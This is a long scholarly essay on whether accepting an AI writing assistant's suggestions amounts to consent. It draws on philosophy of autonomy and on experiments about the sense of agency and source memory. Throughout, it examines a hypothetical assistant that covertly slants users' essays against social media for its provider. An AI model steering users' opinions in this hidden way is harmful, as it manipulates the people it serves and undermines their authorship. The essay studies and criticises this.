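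The new ban sets a much stricter standard for consent. According to the wording quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, making a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person requires their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A keystroke in a text editor could not meet that standard. The older ban on manipulation applies when a system impairs people's decisions and is likely to do serious harm, whether or not they consented. A company can therefore comply with the older ban and still have no valid consent from its users.

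### Nobody knows all the causes

The most serious objection to the unnoticed-influence view is that people rarely know what influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers asked directly.

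Another of the studies is closer to the writer's case. Students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. The words made them more likely to name Tide, but they explained their choice by saying that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

If not knowing about such causes defeated consent, the shoppers could hardly have consented to buy the stockings, and most people would rarely consent to anything. Whatever the assistant did, a half-remembered headline or a bad night's sleep might also have influenced the writer's opinion.

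The best reply is to restrict which unnoticed influences defeat consent. The influence must systematically push many choices in the same direction, and it must be attributable to someone who benefits from it or could have disclosed it. These conditions exclude a bad night's sleep but include a slanted assistant, which favours the same side in essay after essay and whose provider could have said so. A shop that puts its most expensive stockings on the right is somewhere in between, but shoppers already assume that shops arrange goods to sell them, so the shop isn't exploiting a false belief.

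It matters whether the idea of loneliness came from the assistant or from a headline, even though the writer's mind could be in the same state either way. Consent changes what other people may do, so the question is always whether a particular person may rely on it. If you sell your car because a dealer lied to you about its value, the dealer can't use your signature as a defense. But if you sell it to a stranger because you misread a price guide, the stranger has done nothing wrong.

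The writer's consent to the essay may therefore hold for some people and not others. The discussion site had nothing to do with the slant and may publish the essay, and readers may hold the writer to what it says. A provider that slanted the suggestions, or could easily have found the slant and didn't look, can't cite her keystrokes as permission for the influence.

To defeat consent, a systematic influence also has to be material to the task, as the slant is for an opinion essay. An assistant that tends to write "great" instead of "good" will change thousands of sentences without affecting anything their writers care about.

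Even with these limits, the view has an awkward implication. Suppose a writer learns of the slant the next day, thinks it over and says she would have written the same thing anyway. The view still implies that the provider lacked her consent when she pressed the key, although she has no complaint about the sentence.

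## The view that consent depends on what the user would endorse on reflection

The reflective-endorsement view gives more weight to what the writer says the next day, once she knows about the slant. Even if she pressed the key freely, whether the line about lonely teenagers is her own depends on whether she still stands by it or wants to disown it.

On this view, consent depends on how the user would have responded at the time if she had known everything. Her answer the next day is only evidence of that, so she cannot consent after the fact. The idea comes from a long debate about what makes a desire a person's own.

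### Desires about desires

The debate began with Harry Frankfurt's article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want it. Her wish is a higher-order desire, because its object is another of her desires. Frankfurt cares most about which desire a person wants to act on. In one example, a drug addict hates his craving and wants not to act on it. When he gives in, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him (quoted in Pomona College notes on the article). Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

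Gerald Dworkin built a similar idea into an account of autonomy with two conditions, which Vice (1999) sets out in *Personal Autonomy*. Authenticity requires people to identify with their desires after reflecting on them critically. Procedural independence requires that nothing makes this process of identification alien to them, as hypnotic suggestion or subliminal influence would. But Dworkin admits that he has no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, as Colburn (2011) notes in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. A writing assistant could subvert a user's reflection or improve it.

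### Twins with different pasts

Frankfurt did not think a desire's origin mattered to responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

Alfred Mele has spent three decades constructing thought experiments against this view. In the best known, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers, but Ann works much harder. Their dean wants more people like Ann and hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now wants to work all day and wholeheartedly approves of wanting to. Weimer (2009) calls such pairs psychological twins in *Beyond History*. Their minds are alike in every relevant respect, yet most people want to say that only Ann's values are her own. If that is right, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

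People react differently to different implanted attitudes. Mele also imagines Phil, who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons reverse this belief overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Mele doubts that many readers would deny him credit. Readers are much more willing to excuse a kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values and acts on them.

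The writer is more like Phil than like the kind woman, since nothing in her earlier values ruled out criticising social media. Mele's account of when someone is compelled to hold a value doesn't obviously apply to her either. As Weimer explains it, a person is compelled if she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she is practically unable to shed it, and some further conditions hold. The writer read the suggestions and could change her mind again next week. Mele's conditions therefore give little reason to deny that her opinion is her own, but he designed them for drastic cases.

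### Christman's condition

John Christman's condition applies to smaller changes too, because it depends on how the person would react to learning the history. He gave the fullest version in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. It has five clauses, two of which form a single conditional. A person is autonomous with respect to some characteristic if:

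1. She can form effective intentions to act on it.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. If she reflected on it critically and at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate account of how it arose, she would not be alienated from it. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
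4. No distorting factor constrains that reflection.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman describes an alienated person as someone who doesn't merely lack enthusiasm for a trait but feels constricted by it, as though by an external force, and wants to repudiate it. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her commitment on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The condition concerns the trait rather than the process that produced it. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman says that he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods.

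Applying this to the writer stretches it in two ways. The 2009 version covers "basic organizing values and commitments", which an opinion of social media probably isn't. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman leaves open whether his model works for beliefs as well as preferences. It plausibly does, since people disown some beliefs on learning where they came from. You might drop your low opinion of a colleague once you realise it came entirely from someone with a grudge. But people can also check a belief against evidence. If the writer finds good research on lonely teenagers, she has a reason to keep the sentence wherever she got the idea.

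Quante objects that "alienation" is ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the condition is too weak, because it excludes little beyond cases where a person can no longer present a settled sense of herself. If milder discomfort also counts, the condition is too strong, because most people have mixed feelings about much of what they want. The problem is acute for writing, because a user who rereads a sentence they accepted is far more likely to think "that's not quite how I'd put it" than to feel invaded by it.

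### Replay, disclose and ask again

The reflection Christman describes may never take place, but an editor that records its sessions could get users to do something close to it.

The day after the writer posts her essay, the software would replay the session, showing her what she had typed at each pause, every suggestion that appeared, including the ones she ignored, and what she did next. The software would then tell her that the assistant favoured criticism of social media and who had set it up that way. It would ask whether she would keep, change or drop each passage, and whether she still holds the opinion the essay expresses. The questions have to cover the sentences about her nephew, because she typed them in response to a subject the assistant had raised. Since Christman requires reflection in a variety of conditions, the software should ask again a week or two later.

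The questions also have to be about the text. If the software asked only whether she minded what the assistant had done, she might say yes and still want to keep every word, like the pianist with the crotchety teacher.

If she drops the sentence about lonely teenagers, her log records an acceptance that she does not endorse. If she keeps it, her decision is harder to interpret, because she has already published the essay under her name and may not want to back down. In experiments on choice blindness, people even defend choices they never made. Reflection can also mislead a sincere person. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin but tells himself, when he reflects, that he feels only a relative's friendly concern.

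Asking people whether they endorse something on reflection can also change whether they do. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake the relationship. Similarly, a writer who has to justify every sentence may begin to doubt opinions she held long before she opened the editor.

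Even if the replay reliably showed that the writer would approve, that wouldn't settle whether the provider had permission. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes autonomy as non-alienation from autonomy as sovereignty. Roughly, a person has the first when her life fits her own deep commitments, and the second when she has the say over it. If a friend repaints your flat while you are away, in exactly the colours you would have chosen, you may be delighted, but your friend still should have asked. Similarly, the replay can show whether the essay fits what the writer cares about, but not that she had a say in whether the assistant steered her. But Enoch also argues, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, that what people would have agreed to can matter morally. So her approval may make the provider's conduct less serious, but it doesn't mean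 she permitted it.

### Sour grapes

Some influences work by changing what people think they can have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, but he believes the reason is their taste. Elster contrasts this with deliberately adjusting one's aims to what is possible, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy.

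An assistant that never suggests anything favourable about social media makes a favourable essay a little harder to write. The writer has to find every sentence of it herself, while she would get help with a critical essay. She may end up thinking that she never had much to say about her friends abroad. That would be a mild case of sour grapes, in which people value an option less because it is hard to reach, except that here somebody arranged the difficulty.

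Adaptive preferences raise doubts about consent even if nobody deliberately shaped them. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery to keep her ability to work, because everyone around her has taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Her consent is sincere but may not be fully effective. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, reports Enoch's view that choices that fall short of full autonomy in this way lose some of their usual protection against interference by others. One risk of doubting such consent is that a developer who decides that users' choices aren't really theirs might feel entitled to overrule them for their own good.

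Colburn thinks that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because their explanation is covert, meaning that it could not be the true explanation if the person knew about it. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they learn about the advertisements, they can still want ice cream, but the explanation has to change. Either they have found reasons of their own or the desire has become an unwelcome craving.

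The same could be true of the replay. If the writer kept the sentence about teenagers only because of a slant she hadn't noticed, and stands by it after disclosure because she finds it convincing, her approval has a different basis from her original decision to keep it. Colburn requires independence from covert influence as well as endorsement, so on his account she may have become autonomous about the sentence only when she saw the replay. But a slant that moved writers just as much after they knew about it would not be covert in his sense. Experiments that warn writers beforehand can help show whether an assistant's influence is covert.

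### When the influence reaches the judge

The most serious difficulty is that the person who reflects may already have changed. Suppose someone shows Beth the brainwashers' notes. She may agree that the dean behaved outrageously but add that she is glad of the result, since nothing matters more than philosophy. She would be judging her new values by those same values. Weimer objects to Christman's test on these grounds, arguing that the answer to the hypothetical question depends on the person's present state of mind, so twins in the same state must give the same answer. Christman had made a similar point in 1991 against Robert Young, who thought a desire was autonomous if the person still identified with it after learning its source. Christman replied that severe enough conditioning could survive that knowledge.

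His requirement that nothing distort the reflection is meant to deal with this. His examples of distorting factors include drugs, intimidation and schooling that leaves people few opportunities to ask questions. But a manipulator can plant values without damaging the victim's ability to reflect. Weimer points out that planted values can be so central to the victim's identity that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them. She could reason calmly and with all the facts, but from premises that somebody else had chosen.

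Having the user reflect on her reflections doesn't help, because it starts a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that if her approval of a desire needs checking because it might come from manipulation, so does her approval of that approval, and so on without end. Her attitude toward a desire may even be less her own than the desire itself. Colburn describes Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes that she did. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it.

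During the replay, the writer decides whether to keep the sentence partly by asking herself whether social media makes teenagers lonely. If the assistant has already persuaded her that it does, she will say yes. The more thoroughly it has persuaded her, the more reliably she will pass the test, so the test is least useful where the assistant's influence was strongest.

This is a powerful objection, but its force depends on how much of the person has changed. Beth lost the values that would have led her to object. The writer accepted 28 words and still has nearly all her old beliefs, including whatever she thinks of her friends abroad and of one-sided arguments. Christman asks only for piecemeal reflection, in which a person examines one attitude at a time without stepping outside her whole character. After one session, the writer still has plenty of her old beliefs to draw on in doing this.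 Someone who has drafted everything with the same assistant for years may have far fewer.

### Asking an earlier self

Because an AI editor's suggestions may change the views a writer uses to judge them, the editor could ask her what she thinks of social media before it shows the first suggestion. But if that answer always prevailed, she could never learn anything while writing, and even persuading her with an excellent argument would count as violating her consent.

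It would be better to ask her beforehand about the method, such as whether she would accept suggestions from an assistant that argues for one side. This is close to Christman's original condition from 1991, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this condition, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must also not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

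Earlier agreement isn't enough either. In another of Mele's cases, which Weimer retells, an addiction specialist called Alice decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to experience addiction directly. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and wants to end it, but she can't get rid of her desire for heroin. She no longer governs herself, even though nobody tricked her.

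Another possibility is to ask the user later, under neutral conditions. The software could wait a few weeks, show her the best case on each side and then ask what she endorses. That would weaken the assistant's influence, though she would still have read its suggestions. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as neutral. Giving each side equal space seems fair when the question is whether social media is good for society, but not when it is whether smoking causes cancer.

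Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by comparing groups. If writers who had a slanted assistant endorse critical passages more often on replay than writers who had an ordinary one, the slant has probably affected their approval, though the comparison would not show which writers' approval it affected.

Requiring approval from both selves gives the right result for Beth, whose earlier self would have refused, and for Alice, whose later self objects. But it also lets the earlier self veto any change of mind she would have disliked, including good ones. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a less strict approach, in which people whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. That seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to have children. It protects less well against manipulation, because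 an influence could produce a later self whose enthusiasm outweighs the earlier self's objections.

In the most workable version of this view, the writer decides beforehand whether to accept this kind of help and later, fully informed, whether to keep the result. A provider could seek both decisions by disclosing the AI's slant at the start and offering a replay at the end. The writer could still change her mind about anything in between.

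### Opinions made on the spot

The idea of a changed judge assumes that the writer had a view for the assistant to change. "The Construction of Preference" (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives reasons to doubt this. It reviews experiments in which people's answers depended on how they were asked. In some, people considered a bet with a good chance of winning a little money and a bet with a small chance of winning a lot. Many chose the safer bet but then demanded a higher price for giving up the riskier one. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. People with a settled preference should have ranked the bets the same way both times. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for it.

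Opinions on broad questions may often be like this. The writer knew that she liked hearing from her friends and had probably read something about teenagers, but she may never have combined these into a verdict on whether social media is good for society. She may have reached one by writing the essay. If so, the assistant supplied some of the material for her first opinion, and there is no earlier one to consult. In the replay she would be constructing a view again, and news of the slant could push her towards defending social media, just as the suggestions had pushed her towards criticising it.

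Some people have a settled view before they see any suggestion, as a father whose daughter has suffered years of online bullying probably does. Even the writer had planned to start with her friends abroad, and the assistant could divert her from that plan whether or not she had a settled view.

A person can consent to something without having already preferred it. A diner who takes the waiter's advice and orders a dish she has never heard of has agreed to have it. One way to understand this is Christman's distinction between speaking for yourself because you know your own mind best and speaking for yourself because it is your place to do so. He is writing about political debate, where he thinks the second kind of authority matters more, since there may be no fact about what a person values apart from her own endorsement of it. On this view, when the writer says after the replay that she stands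 by the sentence, she is adopting it, and she doesn't have to be right about what she thought the day before.

If people form their views while using the assistant, its slant matters more, because they have fewer settled opinions to weigh against it. Similarly, a diner's consent to a waiter's suggestion would count for less if the waiter were secretly earning a commission on the dish. A provider therefore can't excuse an undisclosed slant by saying that its users had no firm opinions to begin with.

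Constructed preferences also weaken the case for treating acceptance as evidence of what users already wanted. The writer may have thought for years that social media makes teenagers lonely, or she may have had no opinion until she read the suggestion. Her log would look the same in both cases, so a model trained on it might learn what the assistant could get her to accept instead of what she already wanted.

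## Whether feeling in control shows that one was in control

A writer who works out her opinion while using an assistant may feel in charge throughout, as the interviewed writers did. Someone who felt in control could presumably have stopped, so the feeling may be evidence of consent, but how strong that evidence is depends on what produces the feeling. Psychologists have two main accounts of what produces it, and under both, people can feel in control of an action that someone else has steered.

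### Comparing the result with the prediction

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) sets out the classical version. Applied to the accept key, it has five steps:

1. The writer wants the suggested sentence in her draft, and her motor system turns this goal into a command to press the key.
2. The command goes to her finger, and a copy of it goes to a part of the system that makes predictions.
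3. That part predicts what she is about to feel and see, such as the key going down and the sentence joining the draft.
4. She presses the key, and her senses register what happens.
5. The system compares the prediction with the actual result. If they match, she feels that she did it. If they don't, the feeling is weaker or absent.

Moore explains that the brain makes such predictions because a system that waited for feedback from the senses would be slow to correct its errors. The sense of agency draws on the same mechanism. *From action intentions to action effects* points out that people seldom notice this sense until something goes wrong.

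The key that accepts a suggested sentence works almost every time, so the result the user expects nearly always matches the one she gets. This match shows only that the key did what she expected. It would be just as close if the assistant's suggestions were slanted, because it doesn't depend on where the sentence came from or why she wanted it.

According to *The Forward Model*, the comparison explains the immediate feeling but does not fully explain the judgement people make afterwards. Success also seems to matter. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015) reports that people's sense of agency depended more on how well they performed than on how closely the feedback matched their actions. A writer might therefore feel in control partly because her essay turned out well, regardless of who did the work.

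### Thoughts that arrive just before an action

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought people infer their own control much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving it.

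They propose that the feeling depends on three cues. Priority means the thought comes shortly before the action. Consistency means the thought fits what then happens. Exclusivity means nothing else appears to have caused the action. You would stop feeling that you controlled the tree if the branch moved before you thought of it, if a nearby chicken fell over instead, or if you saw a lumberjack pulling on the branch.

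Their "I Spy" experiment tested priority. A student and a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects. Every 30 seconds or so they heard music, their cue to stop. The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction.

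On four trials, the partner had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. The student then rated the stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

Students gave these forced stops an average rating of 52. They rated them more intentional when the word came one or five seconds beforehand than when it came 30 seconds beforehand or one second afterwards. When the partner let the student choose where to stop, the average was 56, about the same as for forced stops with a well-timed word. The students probably didn't steer towards the objects they heard named. When they were free to stop anywhere, they stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from a named object, compared with 7.8 centimetres from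 an object when the word referred to nothing on the screen.

The evidence is thin, however. Fifty-one students took part, but the partner couldn't always force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing and only eight students with usable ratings for all four. The timing effect narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scale is also hard to interpret, because its lower end doesn't mean "my partner did it". Since both people had their fingers on the board, the students may have been rating their share in a joint movement.

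Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2004) found a similar effect when the other possible cause was a computer. People tried to stop a moving square that the computer could also have stopped, and they felt more responsible for the stop if the experimenters had primed them with the position where the square stopped. This makes it more plausible that a well-timed thought adds to the feeling of control, though neither experiment shows how often people mistakenly feel in control in ordinary life.

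Wegner and Wheatley concluded that the real causes of behaviour are always unconscious and that the experience of will is an illusion. If they are right, the illusion would affect every act of consent, with or without an assistant. To ask whether a writer who felt in control really was, we need only the narrower point that someone can feel they intended a result that another person brought about.

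### Crediting someone else

People can also control an action without feeling that they do. In facilitated communication, a discredited technique, a helper steadies the typing hand of a client who cannot speak. Some clients who had never spoken seemed to produce whole reports this way. But when researchers gave helper and client different questions through headphones, the answers matched the helpers' questions. Hundreds of helpers had apparently written the messages themselves while believing that their clients had.

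Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), reproduced the mistake with students. In one of their five experiments, 19 students each placed two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no". A partner, who was again working with the experimenters, rested their fingers on top, and the student had to sense which key the partner wanted to press. Both wore headphones, but only the student heard the questions, such as whether there are 15 months in a year.

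The students answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly, so the answers must have come from them. Yet on average they gave the partner 36 per cent of the credit for influencing the answers. All 19 gave the partner some credit, and six thought the partner had influenced the answers more than they themselves had.

The instructions encouraged the students to credit the partner, since the experimenter had told them that there was something to sense. Another experiment, with 66 students, tested how much belief in facilitated communication mattered. Those who first watched a video presenting it as effective gave the partner 41 per cent of the credit, while those who watched a video debunking it gave 24 per cent. The videos made no difference to how many questions the students got right, so their answers and the credit they gave for them seem to have depended on different things.

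Wegner and colleagues explain the result by a failure of exclusivity. The students had the right answer in mind before they pressed the key, but they could also see another plausible cause. They gave a partner credit for what they had done themselves, which is the opposite of the error in "I Spy", where people took some credit for what a partner had done.

### Measuring agency without asking

When people rate their own control, they may simply report what they believe about the situation. Many researchers therefore also use an implicit measure, in which they don't mention control.

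*Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) introduced the most common indirect measure of the feeling of control. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed a quarter of a second later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of trials, when they heard the tone.

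When participants pressed a key and a tone followed, they judged the key press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when either event occurred alone, so the two seemed 61 milliseconds closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the hand twitch instead, the twitch seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the two seemed 58 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and colleagues called the shortening of the perceived time between a voluntary action and its effect "intentional binding".

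Other researchers doubt that intentional binding has much to do with intention. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, describe experiments by Buehner and Humphreys (2009) in which intentional actions produced no binding unless they caused the event that followed. Buehner later found binding between a mechanical cause and its effect, with no intention involved. On this account, binding shows only that people take one event to have caused another.

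*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a virtual-reality study by Suzuki and colleagues (2019), supported the causal account. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. They then estimated the time between the button going down and the tone that followed. Their estimates were equally compressed whether they had pressed the button or only watched the hand, although they reported more agency when they had pressed it.

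Wiesing and Zimmermann failed to reproduce that result in three experiments with 26 people in each. In the experiment closest to the original, people estimated the interval at 378 milliseconds after pressing the button themselves, 410 after watching the virtual hand and 411 when the button moved by itself. They conclude that binding does depend on intention. However, participants moved their hands to press the button in only one of the three conditions, so the movement could explain the difference.

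Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, designed an experiment to rule that out. Two symbols on a screen kept changing colour at random, while two others stayed white. Pressing the key for a white symbol turned it yellow after a short delay. Pressing the key for a changing symbol triggered one last change, which looked as though it would have happened anyway. People pressed a key and saw a colour change in both conditions, but felt responsible only when the symbol had been white.

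Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. They underestimated it by 131 milliseconds when they felt responsible and by 143 when they didn't, which is not a reliable difference. The same method had shown the usual binding effect in an earlier experiment, where the error was 149 milliseconds when people pressed a key and 79 when they only watched. The explicit ratings were also imperfect, because people denied responsibility for a colour change that their key press had triggered.

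Two other studies suggest that implicit and explicit measures don't capture the same thing. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no significant correlation between the strength of people's binding and their self-reported sense of agency. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding weakened as people learned, although learning normally gives people more control.

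Toida (2026) argues in *Forced Yet Free* that binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, which is separate from the link between a person and a choice. This creates a further problem for consent, because binding can't show who originated the writer's decision. Kong treats originating a decision as a separate level of agency.

### Instructing a computer

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, applied both kinds of measure to people instructing a computer. Their second experiment, with 47 participants after exclusions, used a simple game. In some rounds, people pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a ghost moved that way to gain or lose points. In other rounds, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random.

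On the implicit measure, participants underestimated the interval between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after a correction for the interval's actual length. This underestimate counts as binding. There was no binding between the voice and the ghost's movement, the result they cared about. Whether participants had chosen the direction made no difference to the implicit measure but a large difference to the explicit one. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had picked an arrow, and mostly said they hadn't when they had pressed the space bar.

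The explicit ratings were the better guide to who was in control here, because people who picked an arrow had determined where the ghost went. But the rule was easy to see, and the computer followed a script. It never proposed a direction or tried to influence which arrow people pressed.

People can feel less in control when software does more of the work. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a low level of computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, but a high level reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals. Berberian and colleagues found something similar with automated air traffic control. The writer typed most of her essay herself, so she may have been closer to the low level of assistance, where people still feel in control.

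Implicit measures may also work differently when the partner is a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding reflected the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in human-computer pairs. Researchers therefore can't assume that a timing measure developed with people acting alone will detect how much control writers feel they have over an AI's suggestions.

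### The three cues in a text editor

Wegner's cues might explain how the writer's feeling of control arises, but this is an inference from experiments that involved cursors and yes-or-no keys, not essay writing.

The suggestion about lonely teenagers satisfies priority almost ideally. It appears when she pauses, she reads it, and a second or two later she presses the key. That interval is in the range where the "I Spy" students gave their highest ratings, though in both cases the thought came from outside the person. Consistency is also high, because the words added to her draft are exactly the ones she has just read, and they continue a sentence she began.

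Exclusivity, the absence of other apparent causes, is the weak cue here because the writer saw the suggestion appear and knows that software produced it. According to Wegner's theory, she should therefore feel less like the author of the words she accepted than of the words she typed.

For the sentences about her nephew, by contrast, all three cues suggest that she was the author, because she thought of him and saw no suggestion that mentioned him. If the theory is right, she will feel most like the author in the passage where the log doesn't show the assistant's influence.

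She could also make the facilitators' mistake. If she had already decided to write about loneliness when the assistant suggested it, seeing the suggestion on the screen might lead her to credit the assistant with the idea. The experiment with the two videos suggests that people who think highly of AI would do this more often.

Researchers could test these predictions by varying when a suggestion appears. They could ask writers for their next point before showing the suggestion, then compare how strongly writers claim the point as their own when the suggestion matches their plan and when it replaces that plan. To test exclusivity, they could vary how visibly the words come from software.

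### What a report of control is evidence of

A writer's report that she felt in control is evidence that nobody steered her only if steered writers would be less likely to say the same. The "I Spy" ratings give some reason to doubt that they would be, since students rated the stops they chose only four points higher than the ones their partner forced. In the ghost game, by contrast, people's ratings distinguished well between having control and lacking it, because they could see what they had and hadn't determined. A writer can easily see whether the key worked and whether she could delete a sentence, but not what a neutral assistant would have offered.

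Influence on the choice itself may be especially hard to feel. Wegner and Wheatley describe a study in which people chose which index finger to move while researchers stimulated the brain's motor area with magnetic pulses. The pulses strongly biased the choice, but people still thought they were choosing freely, though the researchers didn't report in detail how they assessed this. Magicians similarly use a technique called forcing to guide a spectator towards a particular card, and Toida cites experiments in which spectators still felt that the choice was free.

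Toida also distinguishes between "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided", which a general question about control combines. The writer could be right about the first two and wrong about the third.

The acceptance view depends mainly on the first two statements, so her report gives it some support. But the editor's design is better evidence that she could have refused, and it doesn't depend on her feelings. The third statement matters most for the unnoticed-influence view, and her report is weak evidence for it, because an influence she hasn't noticed gives her no reason to answer differently. The reflective-endorsement view requires a different question, because how much control she felt at the time doesn't settle whether she would stand by the sentence later.

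A report of low control doesn't prove that consent was missing, since students in the facilitated-communication experiments credited their partners with answers they had supplied themselves. Such a report may still reveal a fault, such as suggestions that come too fast to read, so developers should look into these complaints. But a lack of complaints doesn't show that the suggestions were neutral.

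## Whether people know which words and ideas were theirs

A developer who can't rely on the writer's feeling of control could ask her which parts of the essay came from her. An honest byline depends on the same answer. But she can answer only if she remembers where each sentence and idea came from, and people are much worse at that than at recognizing a sentence they have seen before.

### How people work out where an idea came from

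According to the source monitoring framework, the leading psychological theory on the subject, people have to infer where a memory came from by its qualities. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones: how the thing looked or sounded, when and where it happened, the accompanying emotions, and traces of the mental work that produced it. You may know that a joke was your brother's because you remember his voice as he told it. When such details are missing or too similar, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar an idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. They tend to assume that an idea that comes easily was their own.

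A writing assistant leaves people few details for telling its words from their own. The sentence about lonely teenagers appeared in the writer's draft, in the same font as the rest, seconds after she typed the words before it. It also reads smoothly, as language models' sentences usually do.

People generally recognise things they produced better than things they only read. But producing something can make its source harder to remember if other people's material is very similar. Zindulka and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out an experimenter's sentences, and later mixed up the sources of much of the material. Psychologists call claiming someone else's idea without realising it cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published a study of it in 1989.

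### The AI memory gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory in 184 adults from the US and the UK, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each in a few keywords. They had to think of the ideas themselves for half the problems and paste them from a chatbot for the other half. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

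About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then did the same for the wording. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the four combinations.

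| Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Recognised the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the wording | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had put the AI's ideas into their own words, they correctly attributed only 37.7 per cent of those ideas to the AI and claimed more than three in five as their own. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. They also credited the AI with 36 per cent of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

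The writer's two sentences about her nephew are much like the worst case, since the assistant raised the subject of loneliness and she wrote about it in her own words. If the result carries over, she will probably say a week later that the subject was her idea. It may not carry over exactly, because the participants deliberately picked ideas from a chatbot in a separate panel, and the study did not test suggestions that appear in the middle of a writer's sentence, as this one did.

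### Remembering and guessing

Some of the right answers were lucky guesses. To estimate how many, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into hidden steps. In this model, a person first either recognises a sentence or doesn't. If they recognise it, they either remember its source or guess.

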